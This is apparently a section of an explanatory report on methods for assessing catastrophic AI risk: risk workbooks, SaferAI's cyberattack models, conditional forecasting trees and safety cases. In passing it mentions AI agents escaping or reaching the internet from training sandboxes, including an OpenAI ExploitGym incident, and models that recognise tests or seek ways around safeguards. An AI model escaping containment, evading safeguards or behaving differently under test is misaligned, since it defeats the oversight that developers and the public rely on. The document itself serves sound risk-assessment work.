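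The workbook accounts for dependence within a scenario better than dependence between scenarios. Assessors can use an optional matrix to look for ways two features of a system make each other more dangerous. The overall result is the highest risk level that any scenario received. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that minor risks would not dilute a serious one, as they would in an average. But a maximum, like a separate limit for each hazard, hides how risks add up. Ten independent scenarios could each fall below the top likelihood band but together belong in it. Readers can partly correct for this because the workbook also shows the number of scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood.

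The workbook was an early version in its first user tests when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. They accept that different assessors may reach different results and that estimates of events that have never happened are hard to validate. They defend its breadth by arguing, much as Hitch did, that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the same kind of step-by-step pathways but does not turn them into a quantitative model. This avoids false precision but gives no total.

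*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, from SaferAI, goes further in quantifying one hazard. It presents nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Each model multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage they do. Nine security experts estimated one scenario in full, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. SaferAI experimented with using language models to estimate the rest. One result was that the step at which attackers most often fail changes as AI improves, so a defence aimed at today's weakest step may target the wrong step later.

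Each factor in these models depends on one of two tests of AI ability, so a better AI can raise several factors together. SaferAI otherwise assumes the factors are independent, which it acknowledges is a simplification. Suppose there will be either 100 or 300 attacks, and either 1 or 3 per cent will succeed, with each possibility equally likely. If the two are independent, the average number of successes is four. If more attacks come with a higher success rate, because the same tool helps with both, the average is five. If more attacks come with a lower success rate, because the attacks are clumsier, the average is three. The models also hold defences constant while AI improves, so they leave out the reduction in risk that better defences would bring.

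### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses conditional trees, in which forecasters give the probability of a distant outcome, then the probability if some earlier event does or does not happen. Suppose Anna gives a 10 per cent chance to an AI catastrophe this century and Ben gives 1 per cent. Both think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control for a month before 2030. If that happens, Anna will raise her estimate to 30 per cent and Ben will raise his to 1.8 per cent. Otherwise, Anna will lower hers to 5 per cent and Ben will lower his to 0.8 per cent.

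They agree about how likely an escape is but disagree about what it would mean, so more research on its likelihood will not bring them together. The best events to watch are those that would change a forecaster's mind a great deal, and a tree can identify them long before anyone knows whose forecast for the century was right.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next hundred years. A project this small can show what its participants disagree about, but it is weak evidence about experts in general. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues that conditional questions can help where experts dispute the causes of events as well as their probabilities, as they often do with new technologies.

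A tree records only the connections that someone asks about. Anna might raise her estimate after an escape, and also after a large AI-assisted cyberattack, but those two answers don't tell her what her estimate should be after both. The second event may not change it further if both have the same cause. Asking about every combination soon becomes impractical, and people may misjudge how much they would change their minds.

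### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers took an interest in them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or deploy. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report works in a similar way.

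A written argument can describe any kind of dependence, including kinds that are hard to quantify, but it can also leave the structure unclear. As with Carlsmith's stages, the risk depends greatly on whether safety requires every claim to be true or only one. A reviewer should therefore identify which claims could fail without the conclusion failing too.

The reviewer should also check whether several claims depend on the same evidence. A developer might argue that its model cannot do serious harm, that it would not try to, and that monitors would catch it if it did. If all three claims rest on tests that the model can recognize as tests, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

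A safety case is valid only for the conditions it describes. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July incident, but a safety case based on those tests would have needed revision in May, when agents first reached the internet from training runs, and again when the company restarted ExploitGym. Since the incident, OpenAI has set rules that make such revisions harder to put off. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer could write similar triggers into a safety case, so that a specified event suspends the approval before anyone reconsiders the whole argument.

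The developer usually writes the safety case, wants the product released, and knows the conclusion before starting. The other methods share this weakness to a lesser degree. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using probabilistic risk assessment alongside a safety case, because it starts from how the system could do harm rather than why it is safe.

### Whether anyone can check the whole

One objection to all these methods is that an overall judgement is harder to check than its parts. Another team can repeat a test of whether a model finds flaws in software, but nobody can repeat the next hundred years to see how often AI causes a catastrophe. An analyst who combines ten measurements with a dozen guesses about how they are connected may get a figure that mostly reflects the guesses.

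A reader of SaferAI's post argued that security experts who know a model well would do better to estimate the yearly damage directly than to estimate a chain of factors. Krys, replying for SaferAI, said that experts had found narrower questions easier to answer. But the experiments on decomposition showed that easier questions do not necessarily produce more accurate estimates. Neither side had compared the two methods with real losses, and SaferAI says it has not yet checked its models against incident data.

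*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* best answers the objection by pointing out that people already assign probabilities whenever they make a decision, even if they never state them. Suppose releasing a model would bring society a benefit of $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Someone who approves the release for society's sake is in effect judging that it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A company that would itself gain $10 billion, and could lose at most its own value of $100 billion, would profit on average at any chance below 1 in 10. When the probability is unstated, it is harder to tell which of these calculations led to the decision.

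The reply shows that someone makes the judgement, but not that writing it down makes it more accurate. A precise figure may even lead people to trust a poor estimate. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that analysts describe uncertainty in other ways besides a single probability, since there is so little evidence to base one on. A reviewer could report, for example, that a release looks acceptable unless more than a tenth of the safeguards' failures have a common cause, and let readers decide how likely that is.

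The history of nuclear power gives some evidence that an imperfect estimate can still help. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety, and four years later it rejected part of the study. But *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures that worried regulators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events. Operators also had to write down previously unstated assumptions, which allowed others to dispute them. AI developers cannot expect the same accuracy, because reactor parts such as pumps and valves have failure records, whereas an AI system may lack them and may look for ways around its safeguards.

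Parts of an overall judgement can be checked in ordinary ways. A second analyst can redo the arithmetic, look for causes the first analyst missed, and test several safeguards on the same cases to see whether they fail together. The analyst can also state what the judgement implies about the next few months. If a company had written in June 2026 that agents had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving ExploitGym's sandboxes that summer, it would have had good reason by August to doubt the estimate and the assumptions behind it.
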